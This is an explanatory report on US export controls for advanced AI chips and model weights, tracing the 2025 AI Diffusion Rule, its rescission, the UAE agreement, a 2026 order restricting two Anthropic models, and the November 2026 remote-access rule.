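BIS released the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025 and published it officially two days later. Exporters would have needed a license to send advanced AI chips to any country, although BIS exempted small orders to almost all countries and most sales to close allies. BIS also created a control on model weights. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) ranked the rule among the administration's most ambitious acts of economic and technology policy.

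### Diverted chips and foreign clusters

BIS had required licenses to sell AI chips to China since October 2022, arguing that Chinese military and intelligence services would use them for weapons design, battlefield decisions and surveillance. In October 2023 it extended the requirement to more countries, and to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever they operated.

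The preamble to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), cites credible public reporting that Chinese companies still bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where no license was needed. A worldwide license requirement would let BIS see where chips went and who owned them. Harithas (2025) lists stopping this diversion as one of several competing aims that the rule's drafters tried to balance.

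The rule also aimed to influence where the largest data centers were built. The earlier controls dealt with small quantities of chips, because BIS thought that even a few could help a hostile military. Training the most advanced AI models takes thousands of chips in a cluster, and BIS expected leading developers to build clusters many times larger by 2030. If companies built them in countries with weak security, a foreign government or criminal group might steal the finished models' weights, which, unlike chips, can be copied and sent anywhere instantly.

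BIS saw reasons to allow some of this computing power abroad. It concluded that American developers might need large foreign clusters to stay ahead, and might need to store models near foreign customers to serve them well. It also expected foreign companies to find uses for AI that American ones would miss. BIS therefore tried to let chips be exported in large numbers while controlling where the largest clusters were located and how well their owners secured them.

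### Measuring computing power

BIS set most of the rule's limits in total processing performance (TPP), its measure of a chip's computing power. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. If a chip handles several number formats, the highest result counts.

Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2023 and 2024, can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The result is the same for 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast. The worldwide license requirement covered chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and some weaker chips with a lot of computing power for their area.

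Because TPP can be added up over many chips, BIS could use it to limit whole orders, companies and countries. The low-volume exception, for example, allowed each buyer 26,900,000 TPP per year, or about 1,700 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the same figure, "roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs" (graphics processing units, the type of chip most used for AI). BIS seems to have calculated its limits in H100s throughout, since all its quarterly limits for data center companies come to round numbers of chips at 15,825 TPP each.

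| Limit | TPP | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Low-volume exception, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| Country allocation, 2025–2027 in total | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Country allocation with full increase for security assurances | 1,580,000,000 | 100,000 |
| National validated end user, per country, first quarter of 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| The same, end of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
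| The same, end of 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
| The same, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

These limits would have allowed half as many units of a newer chip with twice the H100's performance. The large numbers were easy to misread. *Computational Resource Control*, a paper from the Indian defense research institute IDSA, put the last limit in the table at "around 5 million TPP", which is about a thousandth of the real figure and would have allowed roughly 320 H100s.

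### Three groups of countries

BIS named 18 favored allies and partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. BIS said it chose places where the government had measures against the diversion of advanced technology and where local companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served the security interests of the United States and its partners.

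A company in one of these places could buy unlimited chips without a license if its ultimate parent was headquartered in one of them or in the United States. A Chinese company's German subsidiary would not qualify. The White House described this as "no restrictions", but buyers had to sign a certificate promising not to pass the chips to companies from outside the group without permission, and not to rent them to such companies for training the most powerful models. For orders totaling about 16,000 H100s or more, the exporter had to send the certificate to BIS.

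BIS left its existing policy in place for the arms-embargoed countries and Macau, and would normally refuse a license. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, lists China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela, Cuba, Iraq and Lebanon among them.

All other countries fell in between, in what lawyers called Tier 2. This was by far the largest group and included Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Companies in most of these countries had previously been able to buy AI chips without a license, although the 2023 controls already covered some of the countries, mainly in the Middle East and Central Asia.

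BIS added two exceptions that let buyers in both the allied and the middle-tier countries receive chips without a license. The first covered chips that manufacturers did not design or market for data centers, such as those in gaming computers. The second covered chips that a private company needed to develop, make or store other chips and computers, since much of the industry assembles its servers in middle-tier countries.

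### A data center in Poland

Under the rule, a Polish company that wanted to install 20,000 H100s in a data center near Warsaw would have had four ways to get some or all of the chips.

The easiest option was the low-volume exception. The company could have bought 1,700 chips each calendar year without a license, and they would not have counted against Poland's allocation. The seller had to ship them directly, without a distributor, and the buyer had to certify that it had not reached the yearly limit. The limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so splitting the order among subsidiaries would not have raised it. By the end of 2027 the company could have accumulated 5,100 chips, about a quarter of its goal.

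BIS considered such quantities well below what training the most advanced models requires, and rough arithmetic supports this. At 40 percent of their peak speed, a typical rate for large training runs, 1,700 H100s would take almost five years to perform 10^26 operations, the level at which BIS controlled model weights.

To buy all 20,000 chips, the company could have applied for a license with a purchase order attached. BIS would have presumed approval as long as Poland had room left in its allocation, and refused further licenses once the allocation ran out. The allocation was about 50,000 H100s from 2025 through 2027 for all buyers without validated status, so this order would have taken 40 percent of it. BIS planned to publish running totals online so that companies could see how much remained. Licenses would normally have lasted only a year, making it hard to reserve chips for later phases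 of construction.

Poland could have obtained up to twice its allocation by giving the United States assurances about how it would protect the chips. A license applicant who wanted more than the allocation could have requested the increase and given BIS the names of Polish officials to contact.

The company's third option was to become a national validated end user, a status for data center owners that met American security standards. It would then have had an allowance in Poland separate from the country's, and would not have needed a license for each purchase. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives the example of a company that draws on the host country's allocation until it is validated, and afterwards only on its own. The 20,000 chips would have fit within the company's allowance, since each validated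 company could have 40,000 in early 2025 and 320,000 by 2027. Several such companies could operate in one country, so Poland's total could have grown far beyond 50,000.

Getting the status would have taken work. The conditions, which appear in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), required the company to:

- meet the security standard for cloud services that handle the US government's most sensitive unclassified data, with an independent check every year;
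- build server rooms without windows, and have either guards patrolling at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time;
- remove dependence on advanced chips and networking equipment from China and other arms-embargoed countries;
- refuse unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of those countries;
- report its chips and customers to BIS twice a year;
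- be able to show that the chips had not left Poland, for instance by timing how quickly they answered signals from nearby secure servers.

The Polish and American governments also had to reach an arrangement, and the company could lose its status if either withdrew. Even with an arrangement in place, the company needed permission to train a model in Poland using more than 10^26 operations. It could train smaller models and run existing ones for customers.

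BIS set the company allowances about 12 months, or one generation of models, behind the cluster size it thought the most advanced models would require. Since the limit for late 2026 was 270,000 H100s, BIS apparently expected a leading cluster in late 2025 to have about that much computing power. Poland's whole country allocation of 50,000 chips would have been less than a fifth of this, but still a lot by the standards of early 2025. One company using all of them in a single cluster, again running at 40 percent of peak speed, could have reached 10^26 operations in about two months.

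Finally, the Polish company could have hosted an American cloud provider instead of owning the chips. Companies from the United States and the favored countries could apply to be universal validated end users, and BIS promised to decide complete applications within 30 days where appropriate. With one approval, they could build data centers in any country that was not arms-embargoed, as long as they gave BIS 180 days' notice of each new site. The chips would not have counted against Poland's allocation. But the Polish company could only have provided the building or other services, because any operator of the chips needed the same universal status, which was not open to companies from middle-tier countries.

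Under the BIS rule, universal validated end users could have placed no more than 25 percent of their AI computing power outside the United States and the favored countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group. American companies with this status would also have had to keep at least half in the United States. A US provider with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore have installed up to 250,000 in middle-tier countries, including up to 70,000 in Poland, and would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States.

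These routes gave middle-tier companies a strong reason to seek validation or work with an American provider. BIS intended this, and wrote that the country allocations would encourage companies to qualify. The routes would have spread American security standards and, by excluding Chinese equipment, kept the largest data centers tied to American suppliers. They also favored American cloud providers, which could use a single approval worldwide, while a Polish or Indian company needed a separate one for each country.

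### The control on model weights

Training a model can take months and thousands of chips, but the resulting weights are files that fit on ordinary storage devices. Someone who steals them does not need the training cluster and can more easily remove the safeguards that developers add to stop a model from helping with, for example, biological weapons or cyberattacks.

BIS required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations. A model is closed if its developer has not published the weights. Biden had used the same threshold for reporting in Executive Order 14110. BIS chose training operations as a reasonable stand-in for capability, because models with a given design tend to improve with more computation, but said it would consider better measures as they became available. Weaker models were already stored all over the world, so controlling them would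 have achieved little.

Companies based in the United States or the favored countries could have moved controlled weights without a license to other such companies, including to sites in middle-tier countries that met certain security standards. BIS would have presumed denial of licenses for companies based elsewhere. The rule also covered models trained abroad on chips subject to American export rules, on the theory that any developer working at this scale would need such chips.

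The control did not apply to a model once its weights were published for anyone to download. BIS found that the benefits of such open-weight models outweighed the risks at the time, and it knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers could modify an open-weight model without coming under the control if the extra training used less than 2 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the original training operations, whichever was higher.

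BIS also let the threshold rise as open models improved. If a developer published a model as capable as closed ones trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, for example, closed models trained with less than that would no longer need a license. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when a better one was free. US AISI and the Energy Department would determine which models were exempt, and BIS would give exporters guidance.

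People abroad could still use American models over the internet, because BIS restricted where companies kept the weights but did not restrict chatbots or the interfaces through which software developers send questions to a model. BIS did warn cloud providers that a foreign company could exploit a loophole by having its American subsidiary rent chips in the United States, train a powerful model there, and then send the weights home. A provider that helped risked aiding an export violation.

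### Objections from industry and abroad

Nvidia had the most to lose, since it made most of the chips the rule covered. In a blog post the day the rule was released, its vice president for government affairs, Ned Finkle, complained that the administration had drafted it in secret in its last days in office. He said the rule would control technology already common in gaming computers and weaken American competitiveness without improving security.

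His point about gaming computers was weak, because BIS had exempted chips that were not designed or marketed for data centers. Defenders answered the concern about competitiveness by saying that most sales would continue. The White House said the low-volume exception covered "the overwhelming majority of chip orders", especially those from universities, hospitals and research organizations. But the number of orders is a poor measure of revenue, because a single large data center can buy more chips than hundreds of universities. The rule was meant to control these large sales, and Nvidia was right that its biggest prospective customers in the middle tier would face new limits.

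The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, objected before the rule came out. Its president, Jason Oxman, warned in an early January letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo that arbitrary limits on sales abroad would hand the world market to competitors. He also criticized the rush and asked for a proposed rule that companies could comment on before it had legal force.

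BIS could defend its process by noting that it had spent a year studying the subject with the Defense, Energy and State departments and the intelligence agencies, and that companies would have 120 days to comment before they had to comply. It also had no legal duty to seek comments first. This was a stronger defense against the charge of haste than against the charge of secrecy, because a year of study inside the government did not involve asking the affected companies in public.

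The claim about competitors depends on how soon other suppliers could replace American ones. Defenders argued that China could not yet make enough advanced chips for its own companies, let alone for export, and that this gave the United States time to set the terms. Critics thought that buyers who could not count on American chips would start looking for substitutes early. Both could be right over different periods, because limits that cost Nvidia little in 2025 could still have encouraged a Chinese export industry by 2030. The generous allowances for validated companies reduced that risk, however.

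Governments in the middle tier objected to their ranking as much as to the limits on chips. The rule put 10 European Union members on the favored list and left off 17, including Poland, Portugal, Greece and Austria. In a joint statement on 13 January, European Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said they were concerned about the limits on some member states. They argued that selling chips to the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

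The rule gave countries with capped allocations several ways to get more chips. A government could double its allocation by offering assurances, its companies could seek validation, and American providers could build data centers there that did not count against the allocation. For a small country, these routes would probably have been enough. But BIS gave only its two general criteria in the rule and did not say how it had judged each country against them, so it was unclear why Poland, a NATO member, had to negotiate for what Ireland got automatically.

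Some critics rejected the whole idea of ranking countries. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) described the result as a two-tier world order in which a small group of countries would dominate the rest through AI, and predicted that the framework would probably fail or even backfire. The defenders' best answer was that outside the embargoed countries, people could still use American models and companies could train all but the most advanced models. But a government that wanted its own leading AI industry would find access to another country's models a poor substitute.

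### Whether the delay protected the rule

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters did not have to comply until 15 May, almost four months into Trump's term. Companies had until 15 January 2026 to meet three of the security conditions for data centers: baseline security, AI-specific cybersecurity and staff vetting. BIS said that the rule placed new worldwide duties on a fast-moving industry, and that a delay would give companies time to understand it and comment.

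Raimondo told reporters that she fully expected the next administration might make changes in response to those comments. Neither her remark nor Buchanan's December prediction of broad continuity suggests that they wanted to limit Trump's choices.

The timing also suggests that the rule was not designed to bind Trump. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the study behind the rule took about a year, so it began long before the election. Much of the validation system was already in the October 2024 rule that made it easier for trusted data centers abroad to receive chips. The election did not prompt the policy, though it may have sped up the final weeks of work.

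An interim final rule from BIS was already easy to withdraw, and the delay made repeal easier still. By the inauguration, no company had spent months under the new system or arranged its business around it. The license exceptions were available immediately, so companies could have begun using them. But a company that applied for universal validated end user status on the first day might have waited until mid-February for an answer. When BIS published the rule, it had not yet listed any governments as having earned larger allocations by giving assurances. With a few more months, foreign governments and American cloud providers might have had approvals they wanted to keep.

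Unlike a proposal, the delayed rule would have started to bind companies to its license requirement on 15 May unless Trump's officials acted to stop it. This deadline put some pressure on them to choose, but only a little, since they could easily have declined to enforce the rule.

Comments on the rule were due on 15 May, the same day companies had to comply, so BIS could not have considered the last of them in time without postponing the compliance date. The docket in the Federal Register (2025) shows 67 comments, a small number for a rule that affected chip sales to most of the world. Companies may have found it more useful to lobby Trump's officials directly.

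A shorter delay might have entrenched the rule better, but it could also have made the rule fail sooner. If BIS had required worldwide licenses within days, it would have disrupted shipments in the week of the inauguration and given the industry an immediate grievance to bring to the new president. On balance, the delay looks like a real handover to the next administration that left the rule exposed to repeal. Biden's officials settled the design and the starting date, and counted on Trump's team to want something similar. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records that BIS abandoned the rule and promised a replacement two days before companies had to comply.

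## What became of the AI Diffusion Rule, 2025–2026

Companies did not have to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule until 15 May 2025, so its opponents had almost four months after Trump's inauguration to get it changed. Nvidia, a technology trade group and two European commissioners had already objected in January. Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025) describes "considerable pushback" from American allies and AI companies, who argued that the rule could weaken competitiveness and hold back innovation. Opponents only had to convince Trump's officials, since BIS could withdraw the rule without going through Congress or holding a comment period.

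On 13 May, two days before the compliance date, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. (This is the date of the BIS press release and the one given in Crowell & Moring's *BIS Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025); Wiley Rein gives 12 May.) Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told his enforcement officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime. BIS promised to publish a formal notice of the rescission and, later, a replacement rule.

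According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS said it reversed course because the rule burdened companies, strained relations with countries relegated to "second-tier" status, and "stifled American innovation". Companies and foreign governments had made similar complaints, so their lobbying probably mattered, though BIS did not say whose arguments had persuaded it.

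### The guidance of May 2025

BIS published three documents with the announcement, all aimed mainly at China. In one, it warned against using advanced AI chips designed by Chinese companies, including three versions of Huawei's Ascend. BIS thought manufacturers had probably violated American export controls in making these chips, so anyone who used them might be breaking a general ban on dealing in goods involved in an export violation. Lawyers differed on how strong the warning was. Crowell & Moring told clients that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violates the controls, while Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* quotes the milder phrase "risks violating".

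Another document concerned cloud providers, which rent out the computing power of their chips. BIS considered it a "red flag" if a provider wanted chips to train AI models for companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries, because the models might support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. BIS could add a foreign company that trained such models to its Entity List of foreign parties that need a license to receive American goods. BIS also advised sellers on how to stop buyers from passing chips on to others.

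The older controls remained, so exporters still needed licenses to send AI chips to China and most of the Middle East, and to sell them to Chinese companies anywhere. But BIS did not replace the licensing system it had dropped. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a trade lawyer's blog post in the National Law Review, suggests that BIS discarded a working system before it had a replacement.

### Eighteen months of non-enforcement

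BIS did not formally rescind the rule until 19 November 2026, about 22 months after issuing it. Companies did not have to meet its main requirements for the first four months, and BIS chose not to enforce them for the other 18.

A press release cannot repeal a regulation, so the rule remained in the export regulations. In late August 2026, CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces those regulations, still showed the 25 percent limit on computing power outside the United States and its favored allies. An exporter that read only the regulations would have concluded that it needed a license to send a large shipment of AI chips to Poland. In practice, the exporter could ship them without one as long as BIS kept its promise.

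When BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement, it also left companies unsure whether it had suspended the 2023 license requirement for firms based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. The rule had moved the older requirement, for the most powerful class of chips, into the same section of the regulations as the worldwide one.

BIS took more than a year to clear this up. On 31 May 2026 it issued guidance that the older requirement still applied because that requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) adds that BIS let legitimate data center operators keep using chips they already had "until further notice". BIS was thus enforcing an old control that the AI Diffusion Rule had moved to a new place in the regulations, while ignoring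 most of the provisions around it.

### The agreement with the United Arab Emirates

Trump's officials negotiated with individual governments instead of ranking all countries in one rule. In May 2025, the month BIS dropped the rule, the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) agreed on an AI partnership. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) describes plans for a cluster of data centers in Abu Dhabi that would use 5 gigawatts of power, beginning with a 1-gigawatt site.

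Biden's limits would have made this difficult. An H100 uses very roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1 gigawatt could run about 700,000 of them. The AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed the UAE about 50,000 through 2027, and a validated Emirati company up to 320,000 more, so several validated companies or American cloud providers would have had to share the site.

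BIS wrote the new relationship into its regulations 14 months later, in a final rule published in the Federal Register on 14 July 2026. It removed the UAE from two groups of countries that face tighter controls because of concerns about chemical, biological and missile programs, and added it to Country Group A:5, which consists mostly of close allies. The Emirati government and approved companies could now receive many sensitive goods under a license exception for trusted partners. BIS also lifted some restrictions related to rockets, drones and missiles, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026).

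BIS approved two companies by name, the Abu Dhabi AI group G42 and its cloud business Core42, to receive even the most powerful class of AI chips without a license. According to Akin's *BIS Upgrades the UAE from Country Group D to Country Group A*, the company receiving the chips and everyone who will use them must be on the approved list, but a purchaser or middleman need not be. Other buyers in the UAE still need licenses, which BIS presumes it will grant.

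This is similar to Biden's system of validated end users. The main difference is how a company qualified. Biden's officials published conditions and numerical limits for every country in the middle tier, whereas Trump's officials made an agreement with one government. That approach suits a country with money and good access to the White House, but a company in Portugal, for example, can learn little from it about what it could get. Relations with the UAE had also been improving before Trump returned. Morgan Lewis notes that the United States recognized the UAE as a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, a status that only India then shared.

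### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a license before exporting or transferring its new Mythos and Fable models. The order covered foreign nationals anywhere, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic responded by shutting off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all users. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented for the government to extend export controls to AI models and access to them.

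Anthropic said the government was worried about reported methods of bypassing the models' safety controls. The company considered the weaknesses minor and common to other models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Reuters obtained Lutnick's letter and reported that he feared military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models, according to Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (2026). Both accounts could be true, since a way around the safety controls would make such misuse easier.

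Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. BIS sends these letters to tell a single company that it needs a license for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement applies immediately, and BIS does not have to publish it or ask for comments. BIS had previously sent such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to Lawfare.

The letter cited two legal provisions. Section 744.22 of the export regulations covers exports for military-intelligence purposes in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Part of the Export Control Reform Act, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Before the letter became public, Just Security had guessed that Commerce was using its powers over weapons of mass destruction.

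Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds both provisions a poor fit. Section 744.22 concerns users from a defined set of countries, but Lutnick restricted the models for all foreign nationals and did not explain which military-intelligence uses they served. It is also doubtful that letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. Under the regulations, a company in the United States can "export" technology by releasing it to a foreigner there, for example by showing them source code. Fable users send questions and get answers without seeing the model's weights or code. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release, and it had long treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

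Commerce could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation. Anthropic has warned about Chinese companies doing this. The Harvard essay answers that engineers can sometimes work backward from a finished program to its source code, yet BIS does not treat giving a foreigner the program as an export of this kind. The comparison is persuasive for ordinary users, but it does not cover Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the weights themselves. The essay accepts that giving them access is probably a release.

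There is no sign that the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights played any part. Neither of the cited provisions depends on it, though it was still in the regulations. The Harvard essay considers the control an unlikely basis because BIS had "rescinded that rule" in May 2025, and Lawfare writes that the rule had only "briefly" put weights on the control list. Both overlook that BIS only announced the repeal in May 2025 and did not remove the entry for model weights, 4E091, until November 2026.

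Lutnick could in theory have revived the rule, but it would not have done what he wanted because it did not cover the use of models online. The public record does not show whether Commerce considered reviving it.

The restriction lasted 18 days. Commerce authorized Anthropic to release the models to specific trusted partners, and Lutnick withdrew the license requirement in a letter of 30 June (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). In July, Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that other agencies had not reviewed the restriction and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026). By contrast, several departments had spent a year studying the AI Diffusion Rule.

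The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, arguing among other things that the models' outputs are informational materials, which sanctions law protects. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) had already questioned the order, describing it as a "significant new application" of export powers that raised questions for the whole American AI industry. Because Lutnick withdrew the requirement so quickly, a court may never decide whether it was lawful.

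### The long wait for a replacement

In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft global chip rule. The draft did not bind exporters, so withdrawing it did not change what they could ship. But the withdrawal left BIS without the replacement it had promised ten months earlier and kept the AI Diffusion Rule in the regulations for another eight months.

As BIS tightened its controls in the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American AI chips. The National Law Review post suggests that smugglers may have taken some of these chips to China, but Chinese companies, which could not buy the chips, had also found that they could rent time on them in local data centers. The 2023 license requirement covered chips "for an entity" based in China, but BIS had not said explicitly whether this included renting. Its general guidance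 on cloud computing suggested that renting was allowed.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the remote-access rule on 15 November 2026 and put it into effect on 19 November, with comments due by 19 January 2027. BIS said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Agencies do not usually say that others wrote their rules. WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes the phrase as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule.

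### Limits on renting chips to Chinese companies

Under the remote-access rule, a seller needs a license if it knows that its AI chips are going to a data center that rents significant computing power to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. BIS set the limit at 12 million "aggregate TPP", the combined TPP of the chips available to these customers. That is about 760 H100s at 15,825 TPP each. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate of 750.

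Training a model with 10^26 operations on 760 H100s, at 40 percent of their peak speed, would take more than ten years. The limit is therefore far too low for a Chinese company to train a leading model, but high enough for it to run existing models or train small ones.

BIS adds together the chips at separate sites that work as a single system, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing customers among them. If it rents 500 H100s to Chinese companies at each of two such sites, BIS counts 1,000. The limit also covers indirect access, for example when a Singaporean company rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese one.

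Sellers must find out who the data center's customers are and who owns or controls them. According to WilmerHale, if the data center does not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use. National Law Review (2026) describes missing information less strictly, as a warning sign that the seller must resolve before going ahead.

A data center operator that begins renting more than the limit to Chinese companies needs a license, even if it did not import the chips and is not moving them. Operators that were already doing so before the rule have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get one. Those that continue without a license "face future export restrictions". BIS will decide applications case by case and has not explained what will count in an applicant's favor. WilmerHale finds no exemption for data centers run by American companies.

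BIS made an exception for chips used only for "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show their customers. It required the seller to report the arrangement and excluded systems that also generate new text or images.

### Five countries and the UAE

BIS also required licenses for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it saw a higher than normal risk that buyers there would divert the chips. It will judge each application partly on how well the country controls its own exports and cooperates with BIS. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt, but their suppliers must send BIS monthly reports on the product, the quantity and the parties involved.

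Law firms have described the list of countries differently. Morrison Foerster and WilmerHale named five in their mid-November alerts. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), dated 1 December, adds the UAE as subject to a new license requirement. The summary in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) supports the shorter list, since it names the five countries as diversion risks and does not mention the UAE.

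The disagreement seems to come from the UAE's unusual status. Until July 2026, the UAE was in a group of countries that needed licenses for AI chips. BIS then removed it from that group but kept a license requirement for most Emirati buyers. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that the November rule preserves this arrangement, including the presumption of approval and the exemption for approved companies. Holland & Knight is right that most Emirati buyers need a license, but the UAE is not a sixth country on the diversion list. Its terms are easier than those for Malaysia, where BIS promises only to consider each case.

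The commerce secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in its system, so the Trump administration did not give up ranking countries altogether.

### The two rules compared

| | AI Diffusion Rule | Remote-access rule |
|---|---|---|
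| Where AI chips need a license | Every country, with exceptions for 18 favored countries and territories and for small orders | About 45 countries, plus any data center that rents enough computing power to Chinese companies |
| National limits | About 50,000 H100s for most countries, 2025–2027 | None |
| Main quantity threshold | 26.9 million TPP (1,700 H100s) per buyer per year without a license | 12 million TPP (760 H100s) rented to companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau |
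| Data center checks | Physical security, cybersecurity, staff and suppliers, for validated companies | Ownership and control of customers |
| Model weights | License for closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations | No control |

WilmerHale notes that the old threshold was more than twice the new one and expects more companies to trigger the new one, but the two thresholds measure different things. Biden's officials limited how many chips a buyer could purchase each year without a license, whoever its customers were. Trump's officials limited how much computing power a data center can rent to companies from arms-embargoed countries and Macau, so a data center in Germany with 100,000 H100s and no such customers would have nothing to count toward the limit.

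The new rule is much easier for most of Europe. For example, the Polish company that wanted 20,000 H100s for a data center near Warsaw would no longer need a license, a share of a national allocation or validated status. It would have to show its supplier who its customers are, and it would need permission to rent more than the equivalent of 760 H100s to Chinese companies.

A similar company in Malaysia is arguably worse off. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, it could have bought 1,700 H100s a year without a license, and BIS would have presumed approval of larger orders while Malaysia's allocation lasted. The new rule generally requires a license for even one chip, and BIS does not presume approval. An American cloud provider building in Malaysia would be exempt from the license requirement. Malaysian customers who want a lot of computing power quickly may therefore turn to American providers,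 much as the AI Diffusion Rule would have encouraged them to.

The title "AI Diffusion 2.0" is half right. In both rules, BIS tried to govern data centers in countries friendly to the United States, measured their computing power in TPP and gave American companies an advantage. Both were also interim final rules, so Trump's version is as easy for a successor to withdraw as Biden's was. But Biden's officials wanted to decide how the world's AI computing power should spread, and set limits even on countries with no connection to China, while Trump's officials wanted to stop Chinese companies from using American chips abroad. Trump's officials dropped the national allocations, the security standards for data centers and the control on model weights, all of which dealt with dangers that don't depend on Chinese customers, such as criminals stealing a model.

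Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) identifies two provisions of the AI Diffusion Rule that BIS kept after the formal rescission. The first is the license exception for companies that develop and manufacture chips and computers. The second extends American export rules to foreign-made AI chips, whatever their destination, if their makers relied on certain American technology. The second matters more because companies such as Nvidia have most of their chips made in Taiwan. Without it, BIS would have had less authority over the data centers it now wants to control.

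### Does BIS have the authority?

The Export Control Reform Act lets BIS control the export, reexport and transfer of goods, software and technology. Renting out computing power is a service, and BIS used to advise that a provider of computing power is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the law to remote access. Congress has not passed the bill, which Latham & Watkins discusses in *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (March 2026). WilmerHale doubts whether the current law supports every part of the rule, since BIS had evidently thought it needed a new law.

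BIS has a reasonable defense for new shipments. The license requirement formally applies to the chips, and BIS has long restricted exports because of what the buyer will do with the goods. Its case is weaker for chips that are already abroad. BIS treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a "transfer (in-country)", even if the chips never leave the building or change owners. It also ordered existing data centers to get licenses within 90 days, but WilmerHale notes that it did not identify the prohibition those licenses would lift.

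In the preamble, BIS went further and claimed that the 2023 ban on exporting chips "for an entity" based in China had always covered some rental arrangements, including those in which a Chinese company used more than half of a data center's computing power. It wrote that companies that had broken this ban should report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such claims "contestable". The words "for an entity" can mean what BIS says they mean, but its earlier statements make that reading hard to accept. In May 2025 it had described training models for Chinese companies in foreign data centers as a red flag for other violations, which would be an odd description if it already considered the largest cases illegal.

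Companies may struggle to test these questions in court because Congress exempted export controls from most judicial review. The Remote Access Security Act would settle whether BIS can regulate rentals in future, if the next Congress takes it up, but it might not help companies that relied on the old advice.

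## Controls on chips and investment in China

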